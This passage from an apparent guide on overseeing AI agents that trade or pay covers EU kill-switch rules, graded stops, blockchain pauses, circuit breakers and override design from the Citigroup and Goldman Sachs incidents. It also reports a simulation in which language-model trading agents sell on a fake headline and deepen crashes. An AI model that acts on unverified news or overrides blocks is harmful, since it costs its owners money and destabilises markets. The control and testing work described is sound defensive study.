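The EU requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch, which it calls "kill functionality". The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), usually known as RTS 6, requires a firm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, including those from clients, at every venue it is connected to. The firm must also know which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. Without that information, it would have to cancel everyone's orders to stop one faulty agent.

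RTS 6 requires that compliance staff always have direct access to the switch or be able to reach someone who does, which prevents a trading desk from being the only group able to stop its own algorithm. The rule does not reserve the switch for a particular job title. An agent that trades or makes payments overnight needs an automatic stop or someone awake who can use the switch.

*Kill functionality* (2017), published by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), allows a firm to use a mixture of switches and procedures, provided that a single decision is enough to withdraw all orders, or any subset, immediately. CQG's *Emergency Controls*, a manual for trading software, describes a page built to meet this requirement, where staff can cancel orders by account, trader, product or algorithm. If an agent has its own algorithm number, staff can cancel only that agent's orders.

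RTS 6 also covers some steps of the procedure other than cancelling orders (step 5). Monitoring systems must raise an alert within five seconds of a relevant event. After an algorithm has repeated an action a set number of times, the system must disable it until a designated member of staff turns it back on. Power Peg needed this kind of limit. A broker that gives clients direct electronic access to a market must be able to cut off their orders. Firms must also test their shutdown arrangements every year.

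If a technical failure stops a firm from cancelling its own orders, it can ask the trading venue to cancel them. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires venues to have a kill switch for this purpose.

These rules probably reach many trading agents. Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading* (2026) explains that trading can count as algorithmic if a computer algorithm decides any aspect of an order beyond where to send it or how to process it afterwards. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* adds that this holds even when humans intervene. An investment firm whose agent chooses the price or quantity of an order would therefore find it hard to avoid RTS 6 by having a trader approve each one. But the duties fall on investment firms, not on a private customer who runs her own agent, and they do not cover payments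 to suppliers, so the manufacturer has to build its own switch.

### When an abrupt stop does harm

The Bank of England's AI Consortium is a group of people from finance, technology and universities who discuss AI with UK regulators. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that some members worried in February that a kill switch could disrupt critical functions, for example by shutting down one system and also impeding payments across the financial system. These are members' views, not Bank policy, and the minutes do not cite a case where this has happened.

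The invented payment company handles 10,000 transactions a day, or about 400 an hour. If it stops everything for an hour to block one bad payment, it delays about 400 good ones, some of which may be wages.

A sudden stop can also make a trading position riskier. Suppose an agent is building the spread from the earlier example, which can lose at most $400, and sends its two orders separately. If the stop takes effect after the agent sells one put but before it buys the protective one, the customer could lose $9,900. Cancelling every resting order can do similar harm, because it removes any stop-loss protecting her shares. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to shut down an algorithm without creating disorderly trading conditions.

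A company can avoid much of this harm by preparing several levels of stop and using the mildest one that deals with the fault. The program at the order boundary has to enforce the chosen level, for the same reason it has to enforce spending limits.

| Grade | What the agent can still do | When it is useful | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new payees | Pay known suppliers at their recorded accounts | Someone suspects a forged invoice | An agent stuck in a loop can pay the same supplier again and again |
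| Reduce-only | Close positions, but not open or enlarge them | A trading agent keeps buying | A manipulated agent can sell everything at a bad price |
| Read-only | See balances and prices, but not pay or trade | Nobody understands what the agent is doing | Nobody is managing its open positions unless staff take over, and it can still leak account data |
| Full stop | Nothing | Someone has stolen the agent's credentials, or losses continue under a milder grade | Genuine payments are late, and staff must manage every position |

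Under reduce-only, the program should allow an order only if it lowers the worst possible loss on the whole account. Checking whether the order closes a position is not enough. If the agent sells the protective put from its spread, it appears to be closing a position but exposes the customer to the same $9,900 loss. Even with this rule, reduce-only would not stop an agent that a fake headline has fooled into selling its shares.

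Staff may have to choose a grade within a minute, without knowing the cause. For an agent that pays invoices, a full stop is usually sensible because an hour's delay rarely does much harm. For a trading agent with open options, reduce-only may be safer if nobody is available to take over. The program can tighten the grade automatically if losses continue or nobody responds to the alert, but only a person should loosen it.

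A full stop is also less disruptive if staff have another way to make urgent payments. The manufacturer's finance manager could keep a separate login at the bank and a list of payments that cannot wait, such as wages. This doesn't fully answer the consortium members' concern, because if many banks relied on one shared payment system and someone shut it down, their staff might have no other way to make payments.

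### Emergency pauses on blockchains

Two large thefts give an idea of how quickly people use a blockchain service's emergency pause and how much money this saves. These well-known disasters are not a representative sample, and neither began with a malfunctioning agent.

Balancer is a cryptocurrency exchange where customers deposit tokens in shared pools for others to trade against. On 3 November 2025, an attacker used a rounding error in its code to drain several pools. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, monitoring software detected the first abnormal trades at 7:46 a.m. UTC, and every pausable pool of the newest type was frozen about 21 minutes later. Detection was fast, so most of the delay came between the first warning and the pause.

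The older pools had the largest losses. Balancer could pause each pool only for a limited period after its launch, and many were "outside the pause window", according to a company statement quoted in FXStreet's *DeFi platforms face scrutiny after $120 million Balancer hack* (2025). The security firm BlockSec concluded that the inability to pause worsened the losses and allowed copycat attacks. The first of these came 53 minutes after the original attack, according to Rekt.

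Estimates of the theft differ. AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack* reports Balancer's own figure of $121.1 million and another $19.3 million protected by the pauses. An expiry date on the pause limits how long developers can freeze other people's money, but here the power to stop the pools expired while they still held customers' deposits. A company can make the same mistake with an agent if the treasurer's emergency login expires after 90 days while the agent's access renews automatically.

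The theft also led to a much broader shutdown on Berachain, a separate blockchain with an exchange built on Balancer's code. About two hours after the attack began, the network's operators halted the whole blockchain, which stopped every other user's transactions too. They later recovered $12.86 million.

Even a very fast pause would have come too late to prevent the Kelp theft. Kelp issues a token called rsETH. On 18 April 2026, an attacker took 116,500 of these tokens, worth about $292 million, from the bridge that moves them between blockchains. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) reports that a group of keyholders froze Kelp's main contracts about 46 minutes later and blocked two further attempts. BlockSec mentions one blocked attempt, for 40,000 tokens worth about $95 million.

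All $292 million left in a single transaction, so pausing even one minute later would have saved none of it. Only a control that acted before the transfer, such as a cap on its size or a compulsory delay, could have prevented that loss. The pause was still worth having because it appears to have prevented further theft, equal to about a quarter of what the attacker would otherwise have taken in total.

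After the Balancer theft, the security firm Trail of Bits, which had reviewed Balancer's code in 2021, published *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025). The report advises services to add rate limits and time locks to their emergency pauses, so that an unknown fault does less damage before anyone reacts.

### Cutting off access to payment networks

All the stops described so far depend on the company, its bank or broker, or the service that holds the money. Denton proposes a kill switch that could work even if the company running the agent does nothing. If agents come to rely on networks such as Visa, SWIFT (which carries payment messages between banks) and Stripe (which processes online payments), withdrawing an agent's access to them could stop it.

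Denton argues that payments pass through a few large firms that can see and block them. Governments already use those firms to enforce sanctions and rules against money laundering. A network can also restore access later, so a mistaken decision is reversible. Denton suggests preparing by registering the wallets that agents control, capping what they can spend and giving authorities the power to cut off agents in high-risk situations.

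The networks would first have to know which payments come from an agent. An agent that logs in as the finance manager looks like the finance manager, and blocking her account would also stop her own payments. Registration would help identify agents run by honest companies, but a criminal would have little reason to register. Cutting off a large group of agents at once could also cause the interruption that the consortium members feared.

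Some losses don't go through a payment network. For example, an agent can lose the whole balance of a brokerage account through bad trades. Cryptocurrency is another gap, as Denton acknowledges. He argues that people still need exchanges to turn it into ordinary money, and that regulators can monitor those exchanges. Monitoring might make stolen tokens harder to spend, but it would not have stopped Lobstar Wilde from sending its tokens to a stranger.

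Withdrawing an agent's access can also be too slow. Denton recounts how a journalist's shopping agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking him. It completed the purchase before anyone had a reason to withdraw its access. A network also has to receive a report, identify the right agent and act, which could easily take longer than using the company's own switch.

Withdrawing access is most useful as a backup, because it can still work when one fault has disabled both the agent's limits and the company's switch. It does least harm when the agent has its own card or account that the bank can block separately. The manufacturer should find out in advance whom to call at the bank outside business hours, and whether that person can block the agent without freezing the payroll account.

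## Pauses that halt a whole market

A kill switch stops one firm's agents, but it doesn't help when the agents of many unconnected customers sell the same share at once. Suppose 400 customers of eight brokers each own 300 shares of a company, worth $100 a share, and their agents all read the same false report. Each broker receives about 50 sell orders for $30,000 each. No order exceeds a cap, no agent looks faulty, and no broker can see the orders at the other seven. Together the agents are selling $12 million of the company's shares within a few minutes.

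Everyone can see the price, however, so exchanges use price falls to decide when to stop trading.

### The two kinds of pause in the US

A market-wide halt begins when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, falls far enough below its previous day's close. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which exchanges and large trading firms wrote at the SEC's request, sets out the thresholds. A fall of 7% stops all share trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends the trading day. If the index closed at 5,000 yesterday, trading stops today at 4,650, 4,350 and 4,000. The first two halts can each happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m.

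The single-stock pause is called Limit Up-Limit Down. For large stocks, Wang and Saxena write, the price cannot move more than 5% from its average over the previous five minutes. If that average is $100, nobody can trade below $95 or above $105. If the price stays at the edge of this band for 15 seconds, trading in the stock pauses for five minutes.

Because the band follows a moving average, it catches sudden falls better than steady ones. If the price drops from $100 to $95 in a second, it reaches the lower edge immediately. If it falls by $1 a minute instead, it can lose 10% without reaching the edge. After ten minutes the price is $90, but the average of the last five minutes is $92.50, so the lower edge is about $87.90.

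The market-wide halt has a fixed reference point, so even a slow fall in the whole market eventually triggers it. But it hardly responds to a fall in one company's shares. If the company makes up 1% of the index, a 10% fall in its shares lowers the index by 0.1%.

### The halts of March 2020

The market-wide halt took effect four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to the pandemic.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point of the day | Close |
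|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| 16 March | 9:30 a.m., one second after the open | −12.2% | −12% |
| 18 March | 12:56 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The MWCB Working Group concluded that the halts calmed the market and did no harm. After trading resumed, volatility fell to about the level of other turbulent days that spring. That comparison cannot show what would have happened without the halts, and the exchanges were evaluating their own rule.

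*Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* found that the halts helped on balance. It used a difference-in-differences method, which compares the change in a group affected by an event with the change in an unaffected group. Volatility and the gap between buying and selling prices rose immediately after the market reopened, but trading volume also rose, and investors bought more of the stocks that had fallen furthest.

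Even a well-rehearsed halt did not stop all trading at once. The exchanges automatically halted more than 9,000 stocks and funds, but staff at CME, where futures on the same index trade, halted trading by hand after hearing of the halt on a conference call. This took about a minute each time, and traders exchanged roughly 4,400 futures and options contracts during the four delays.

### The pauses of 24 August 2015

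The single-stock pause worked much less well on 24 August 2015. Prices were already falling before the market opened at 9:30 a.m., and the most heavily traded exchange-traded fund (ETF), a fund whose shares trade like a company's, was down more than 5% before the open, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015).

InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* gives the SEC's count of 1,278 pauses that day. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, or about three each. The ICI, which represents fund companies, counted more than 1,300 and noted that some began within a minute of a reopening. Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that only 302 of 1,569 ETFs had a pause, though.

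An ETF should be worth about as much as the shares it holds. That morning, nearly half of those shares had not begun trading when the New York Stock Exchange opened, so traders struggled to value the funds. Gerig and Murphy attribute the pauses to a surge in trading just as the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell pulled back. Eric Noll, who ran the broker Convergex, argued that the pauses then made matters worse. SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting* summarises his argument that those firms often stayed out of the auctions that restart trading, which kept the cycle of pauses going.

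An agent that trades funds needs a rule for mornings when some of the shares in a fund have not traded. The last prices of those shares may be hours old, and an agent that uses them to decide whether the fund is cheap can be badly wrong. The program that checks the agent's orders could refuse any order that depends on a price older than, say, a minute.

### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker at the start of 2016. Trading stopped for 15 minutes when the CSI 300 index of large companies moved 5% in either direction, and for the rest of the day when it moved 7% (BOFIT, 2016).

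On Monday 4 January the index fell 5%. Bloomberg's *China's seven-minute selling frenzy that shook global markets* (2016) reports that the loss reached 7% seven minutes after trading resumed, and that a head of sales trading described investors rushing to get out during the first stage. *China's Trading Day Only Lasted 29 Minutes* (Cendrowski, 2016) reports that it happened again on Thursday, and the market shut for the day after 29 minutes. The regulator suspended the rule that evening, and its spokesman said the negative effect had "outweighed its positive effect" (Lee and Shen, 2016).

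The US had already had a similar experience on 27 October 1997, when a fall of about 4.5% in the Dow Jones index halted trading for half an hour. The index kept falling when trading resumed, and a total fall of about 7% closed the market for the day. The MWCB Working Group reports a later view that the two thresholds were too low and too close together, and that the prospect of a full closure may have added to the selling. The exchanges then raised the thresholds to 10%, 20% and 30%. These were too high to trigger a halt in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the index fell about 9% and rebounded within minutes, so the exchanges lowered them to today's 7%, 13% and 20%.

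### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

Critics of circuit breakers call this rush the magnet effect. An investor who expects trading to stop when the market has fallen 7% may sell when it has fallen 6%, to avoid being stuck with her shares. If enough people do the same, their sales cause the halt.

MIT Sloan describes a model by Chen and colleagues that gives this some theoretical support. The model compares the same market with and without a circuit breaker. With the breaker, volatility rises sharply as the price nears the threshold. Wang, Kim and colleagues studied the two January days in China and concluded that the halts failed to stabilise the market and made prices slower to reflect the news. They also describe a magnet effect near the thresholds, though not every study of those days finds one.

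The evidence from March 2020 mostly contradicts this. The WFE, a trade body for exchanges, analysed detailed trading records and found that traders held back from aggressive trading just before the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy thought prices appeared to fall faster as the decline approached 7%, but it also cited the New York Stock Exchange's observation that on three of the four days the market then stayed near that level.

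The MWCB Working Group concluded that there was no magnet effect at 7% or 13%, partly because the index fell beyond 7% after each halt and settled at a different level each day. This is weak evidence, since traders can rush toward a threshold and then keep selling when the market reopens. The WFE's test is more direct because it uses behaviour before the halt, but four halts are a very small sample and the WFE's members run the exchanges.

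The rules may explain much of the difference. In China only two percentage points separated a short break from a full closure, compared with 13 points in the US today. Investors have more reason to sell quickly if they might be unable to trade until the next day. The working group drew no conclusion about the 20% threshold, which closes the US market for the day, because the index has never come close to it under the current rules.

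### How three models traded on bad news

All of this evidence concerns markets where people and conventional programs traded. The fake-headline test mentioned earlier was the first part of a larger experiment on language models. Wang and Saxena measured how three models trade, then put agents that decide the same way into a simulated market. The models were gpt-5.6-luna (Luna), deepseek-v4-flash (DeepSeek) and gemini-3.5-flash (Gemini).

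Each model received 108 market descriptions, three times each. Each description gave recent prices and the model's holding of 300 shares, either just bought or at a 3% loss. Half of the descriptions included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model had to buy, sell or hold.

With the headline, DeepSeek and Gemini sold every time and Luna sold 77% of the time, nearly always the whole holding. Without the headline, Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89% of cases when the price had dropped 6% in five minutes and the holding was at a loss. Gemini often bought after a fall, but sometimes sold if the holding was already at a loss.

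The models did not always act on false news. When Wang and Saxena showed them a false 2013 news tweet about explosions at the White House, Luna nearly always held and usually replied that the report needed confirmation. Gemini sold in 28% of cases when the tweet named Barack Obama, and most of its other replies identified the old hoax. It sold in 96% of cases when the tweet said "the President" instead. Gemini seems to have recognised a famous hoax from its training data, which would not help against a new one.

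### What 400 agents did to a simulated market

The simulation covers one hour of trading in one stock that is always worth $100. Selling pushes the price down by $0.40 per 1,000 shares in calm conditions and by up to $2 in turbulent ones. Other traders buy when the price is below $100 and sell when it is above, so the price tends to move back toward $100.

Each agent holds 300 shares and decides once every four minutes, the time a popular open-source trading agent took per decision in a separate test. It acts at the rates measured in its model's answers, so if DeepSeek sold in eight of nine answers for a given situation, a DeepSeek agent in that situation sells with a probability of 89%. Wang and Saxena ran each setting 50 times with three kinds of shock, and counted a fall of at least 5% as a crash.

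With no agents in the market, the fake headline lowered the price by 0.1%. It caused a crash in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents and in 92% with 200. With 400 agents, every run crashed, whichever model the agents followed. In one typical run, the price fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes, but the agents' owners did not recover their losses because the agents had sold most of their shares near the bottom. With 400 agents, the owners ended 5.2% worse off than if they had held their shares.

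The 400 agents held 120,000 shares between them. When a single large seller sold the same number of shares over ten minutes, the price fell only 2.6%. The agents pushed the price down further because they sold within one four-minute cycle, faster than the other traders could buy.

Agents also worsened crashes they didn't start. A large outside sale, modelled on the flash crash of 2010, lowered the price by 9.2% on its own and by 17.3% with 400 DeepSeek agents. Luna agents didn't deepen the fall, because they don't react to prices alone. The price fell further, by 35.9%, when the DeepSeek agents made decisions faster, once every minute.

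The exchange's single-stock pause did almost nothing to limit the sell-off after the headline. In 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents, it never started. The sales were spread over four minutes, so the average price used to set the band fell along with the market price, which never stayed at the band's edge for the 15 seconds needed to trigger a pause. In the outside crash, the pause started about twice per run, but the price still fell 12.9%.

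Wang and Saxena then gave the agents controls that work without input from the model. The first is a rule-based halt that freezes an agent's new orders for ten minutes when the price falls unusually far within one minute. The second is a pair of hard limits, a cap of 300 shares per agent and a rule that stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. The third lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall with DeepSeek agents.

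| | Fake headline | Large seller | Outside crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Exchange pause only | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |
| Second source only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Rule-based halt only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Rule-based halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The rule-based halt provides most of the protection. It reacts within a minute to a price that every broker can see, so no broker needs to know what the others' customers are doing. It stops only the agents, whereas an exchange pause also stops the buyers who would have brought the price back up.

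The halt sometimes triggers falsely. In an ordinary hour, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times. It stopped 400 Gemini agents 2.4 times, because their own purchases moved the price. Requiring a larger fall before the halt reduced these averages to 0.2 and 1.5.

### Halting an agent or selling its shares

Under the 3% limit, an agent stops trading and keeps its shares. Wang and Saxena also tested the stop-loss that many investors would expect instead, which sells the shares before they can fall further. With the stop-loss, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

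The first agents to reach a 3% loss sold, which lowered the price and pushed more agents past 3%. Those agents then sold too, triggering the next round of sales. The rule-based halt did not prevent this in the outside crash because the stop-loss orders bypassed it, and all 150 of those runs collapsed.

Wang and Saxena themselves count the lack of an enforced stop-loss as a weakness in published trading agents. One customer with 40 shares can use a stop-loss without affecting anyone else, but a broker that gives 10,000 agents the same 3% default creates the conditions for a collapse. The reduce-only grade of a kill switch would not have prevented these crashes either, because it still allows sales.

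A halted agent can't sell even if the bad news is true, so Wang and Saxena also ran a version in which the stock really lost 8% of its value. Without controls, the agents' sales drove the price about 10% below its new value, and their owners did 4 to 6 percentage points worse than if they had held. With the halt and the limits, the price settled almost exactly at the new value. In the simulation, however, the price always returns to what the stock is worth, and the stock loses value only once. If a real company slides toward bankruptcy over several days, an owner whose agent has stopped needs to hear about it quickly and decide for herself what to do.

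### How far the simulation applies to real markets

The crash depends heavily on the agents acting at the same time. When each agent had its own decision cycle of one to ten minutes, 400 agents crashed the market in only 13% of headline runs. Real agents don't share a decision cycle, so this version is probably more realistic. Separate cycles raise the number of agents needed for a crash, but 600 agents still caused one in 97% of runs.

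Other changes had similar effects. When each agent split its sale into four orders, 200 agents no longer caused a crash, but 400 still did every time. When the agents' prompts described five different kinds of investor, 200 agents crashed the market in 4% of runs and 400 crashed it in all of them.

The simulated stock is also thinly traded. In a market five times as deep, it took 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. Wang and Saxena point out that this is about 1% of the agentic accounts at Robinhood, though they would all have to trade one stock on one model's decisions. The comparison makes a crash look easier than it is, because each simulated agent holds $30,000 of the stock, while the average agentic account at Robinhood holds roughly $1,700 in total. Matching the 1,500 agents' $45 million would take more than 26,000 accounts with all their money in the same stock.

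The agents had followed a table of earlier answers and did not see the crash they were causing. To test whether this mattered, Wang and Saxena had Luna make each decision live during the ten minutes after the headline, in about 10,000 separate calls. With 200 agents, the market crashed in 9 of 10 runs, the same as with the table.

The simulation leaves out most of a real market, including people who might recognise a hoax, the company's own denial and trading in related stocks. It shows how a crash could happen and which controls would interrupt it, but not how likely a crash is. The findings on controls are more reliable than the crash rates, because across 15 variations the halt and hard limits kept every fall within about one percentage point of the level without agents.

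### Market-wide safeguards against faulty AI

In April 2026 the Bank of England told Parliament that it was simulating herding by AI agents and rejected a committee of MPs' charge that it was taking a "wait-and-see" approach, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum on 30 June, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability warned that agents could amplify volatility if they respond similarly to the same triggers (Breeden, 2026). She asked whether markets need guardrails like circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. She posed this question for simulations the Bank is running with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central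 banks.

The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026) notes that Breeden did not propose specific rules. Some headlines sounded more definite, such as Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*. Seers (2026) saw a potential shift even without specific rules, because the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. Breeden also said trading firms so far use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research, though this could change quickly.

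A pause could stop all trading or only trading by agents. Stopping everyone is simpler, since exchanges already know how to do it, but it also shuts out buyers. Stopping only the agents worked well in Wang and Saxena's simulation, but an exchange would have to know which orders come from agents. Investment firms in the EU already have to know which algorithm sent each order, but a private customer's broker would have to label the agent's orders before sending them on.

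## Lifting a block and recalling a payment

Every control described so far will sometimes block a genuine transaction and sometimes pass a bad one. The override channel therefore has to be able to release a blocked transaction and to stop or recall one that the controls have passed.

Stopping a payment should be quick and easy, while releasing a blocked one should take some effort, because a mistaken stop usually costs far less than a payment to a fraudster.

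| | Releasing a blocked transaction | Stopping or recalling a transaction |
|---|---|---|
| Who may do it | Named people other than the sender, and never an agent | Anyone on duty, and the agent for its own transactions |
| What they must see | Which rule blocked it, the amount next to the limit, any missing data, and related transactions | Whether it is waiting, in flight or final, and whom to contact |
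| Second person | For large amounts, or when the same block trips again | Not needed |
| Expiry | After one transaction, or within hours if unused | A stop lasts until someone with release powers ends it |
| Record | Who released it, when and why, and what the screen showed | When staff asked, when the other side confirmed, and how much money came back |
| Nights and holidays | Most releases can wait for the next working day | Always available |

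The agent's credentials should not work on the release function. The agent can still ask for a release and give a reason. But a manipulated agent can write a persuasive reason, so the screen should label the reason as the agent's claim and show it below the facts from the company's records.

### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022, a UK bank holiday, a trader at Citigroup's London securities business meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) explains that the order-entry system had one box for the value in dollars and another for the number of units of a share index. The trader typed 58 million into the second box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a $444 billion basket of orders in 349 stocks.

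The trader checked the size, but in a field that relied on an outside price feed. The feed was down, so the system used −1 as the price. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked close enough to the expected number. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value.

A pop-up then listed 711 warnings. Only 18 were visible at a time, so reading them all would have taken 40 screens. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the safety of banks, reports 65 warnings about hard blocks and 646 about soft ones. One soft block applied to the whole basket, which was more than 4,000 times larger than the block's $100 million threshold. Its warning was at the bottom of the list and, because market data was missing, did not give the basket's value.

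The trader could click "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and chose to override. The hard blocks still removed 58 of the orders. A second pop-up then showed the total value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

Both regulators rightly criticised the design of the first pop-up, but the trader also clicked through the second, which was short and gave a correct total. Traders may have become used to closing these messages. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, a trader told Citigroup after a smaller incident in November 2020 that the warning pop-up appeared frequently because of problems with market data and price limits.

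A hard block on the value of the whole basket would have stopped every order. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had such a block since 2013, and its limit was $4 billion by the time of the incident. The London desk got the same block 11 days afterwards. That limit would easily have caught this error. But it is 69 times what the trader meant to sell, so an order fifty times too large, at $2.9 billion, would trigger only the soft block.

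Forcing people to scroll through the warnings might make some of them stop and think. It would do little for an agent, so the tool the agent uses to send orders should not include an override option.

### Why accounts of the blocked amount differ

The FCA (2024) announced that Citigroup's controls had blocked $255 billion, but reported in its formal notice that hard blocks stopped $248 billion. The other $7 billion was orders that the order-entry system accepted but the trade-execution system did not.

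| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader created | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks at order entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent on by the trader | 291 | $196 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading system | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | About $25 billion |

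The trading system rejected the seven orders because data was missing and markets were closed for the holiday. No control had recognised them as mistakes, so $248 billion is the better measure of how well the blocks worked. The law firm Linklaters says in *The Citi fat finger fines ... and UI design* that automated systems blocked 95% of the basket, but that figure appears to include the orders suspended after trading began.

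Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest. The trading algorithm split each order into small pieces to sell over the whole day, which helped limit the total. Even so, an index of European shares fell just over 4% from its previous close within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

### Alerts that nobody acted on

Citigroup had two teams watching for such errors, but the trader found this one first. The desk that normally monitored orders from Citigroup's own traders was on scheduled leave. It had handed over at 8:48 a.m., eight minutes before the order, to a desk that usually monitored orders from outside clients.

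Within six seconds of the order reaching the trading system, the monitoring screen received 284 alerts, each about an order worth more than $25 million. The covering desk did not escalate them. As prices fell, its staff answered clients' questions, phoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why. They did not connect the fall with Citigroup's own orders.

At 9:07 a.m. the trader opened a screen showing the desk's overall position. The position should have been about $1.1 billion above zero, but it was $800 million below and falling fast. The trader went back to the order, saw the mistake and cancelled the order at 9:10 after several attempts.

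The second monitoring team's software filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team emailed the covering desk at 9:31, more than 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled. When nobody replied, the team waited four hours before following up.

The covering desk could also resume trading in stocks that the system had suspended for a large price move. If its staff had attributed the falling prices to ordinary market news, they could have restarted some of the erroneous sales.

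A single alert that one trader had just sent $189 billion of orders would have been much harder to overlook than 284 separate ones. The system could send it to a named person, then to someone else if the first person didn't acknowledge it within a minute. Both people should be able to stop the orders themselves. The manufacturer's agent needs the same arrangement on holidays, when the person covering may not know what its normal payments look like.

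### Goldman Sachs lifts its own circuit breakers

The Citigroup trader dismissed warnings about their own order. At Goldman Sachs in August 2013, someone in a separate monitoring unit lifted blocks on orders that other people's software had sent.

Goldman had just introduced a system to match its own options orders with those of its clients. Its own orders were supposed to stay inside the firm until they matched. According to the SEC (2015), a configuration error turned them into live orders priced at $1 each on 20 August, and Goldman sent about 16,000 of them to exchanges in less than an hour.

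Goldman had circuit breakers that cut off outgoing orders when the number of messages rose too fast. When they tripped, an employee lifted several of them. According to SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* (2015), a summary of the settlement order, staff lifted the blocks repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterwards. About 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes of the opening.

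The employee believed he had the authority to lift the blocks, and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). The SEC found that Goldman had not properly circulated its policies on the circuit breakers and that the responsible employees did not fully understand them. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports that the employee's unit did not know about the new system and that he did not get authorisation from the options traders.

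If a release needs a second person, that person has to approve it explicitly, because someone who says nothing may not have noticed the request. The program can enforce this by keeping the block in place until both people have confirmed.

The employee's screen should also list the held orders. A high message rate can mean a busy morning, so the employee can't decide from the rate alone whether to lift the block. A list of the held orders would have shown the same $1 price repeated. When a circuit breaker trips again soon after someone lifts it, the cause is probably still there. The first release could need one person, the second two people, and the third an explanation of what went wrong.

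Before the market opened, other Goldman staff had halted the creation of new orders and begun cancelling the bad ones. They seem to have been doing this while another team was lifting the blocks and releasing orders. Once anyone has ordered a stop, the program should refuse all releases until a person with authority over both teams ends the stop. The program should always let cancellations through, because otherwise staff will have a good reason to lift the block.

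Goldman could have lost $500 million but lost about $38 million, because exchanges cancelled many of the trades or adjusted their prices under rules for clearly erroneous trades. It also paid a $7 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The manufacturer could not count on a similar reversal, since no comparable rule lets its bank take back a payment just because the amount is plainly wrong.

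### Blocks that stay lifted

A release should let one transaction through and leave the limit unchanged for the next. A Citigroup control suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far after the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, staff raised the threshold from 5% to 15%. The change may well have been sensible at the time, but nobody reviewed it for over two years, and on 2 May 2022 the control suspended only eight orders. The FCA concluded that a 5% threshold would have suspended more orders and reduced the amount sold.

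If staff need to loosen a limit temporarily, the program should require an end date and automatically restore the old limit on that date. Anyone who still needs the looser limit can then ask again.

Staff who can edit limits can also avoid the override process. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders changed the maximum size in a price-quoting system about 985 times without the required approval, which they did not know they needed. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority, 31 of these changes raised the maximum. Those 31 most needed approval, and a reviewer faced with all 985 could easily have missed them. It would be better to let traders lower the maximum freely and make the software refuse any increase without a second person's approval.

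Linklaters interprets the two notices to mean that trading staff should not relax a limit unless a separate risk team authorises it, and suggests that firms build this rule into their systems' permissions. The manufacturer already divides the work this way, since the finance manager approves payments and the treasurer sets the limits.

A log of overrides is useful only if someone reads it. In August 2020, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody in its European business monitored whether traders were right to override soft blocks. The auditors named the order-entry system later involved in the $444 billion error and warned that erroneous orders might go through and disrupt the market.

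### Releasing one half of a pair

Another Citigroup incident shows why the person releasing a transaction needs to see related transactions. In May 2018, a client wanted to move about 3.5 million shares from a rival bank to Citigroup. To do this, Citigroup had to send a buy order and a matching sell order at the same closing price. An exchange rejected both because each exceeded its €20 million limit for a single order.

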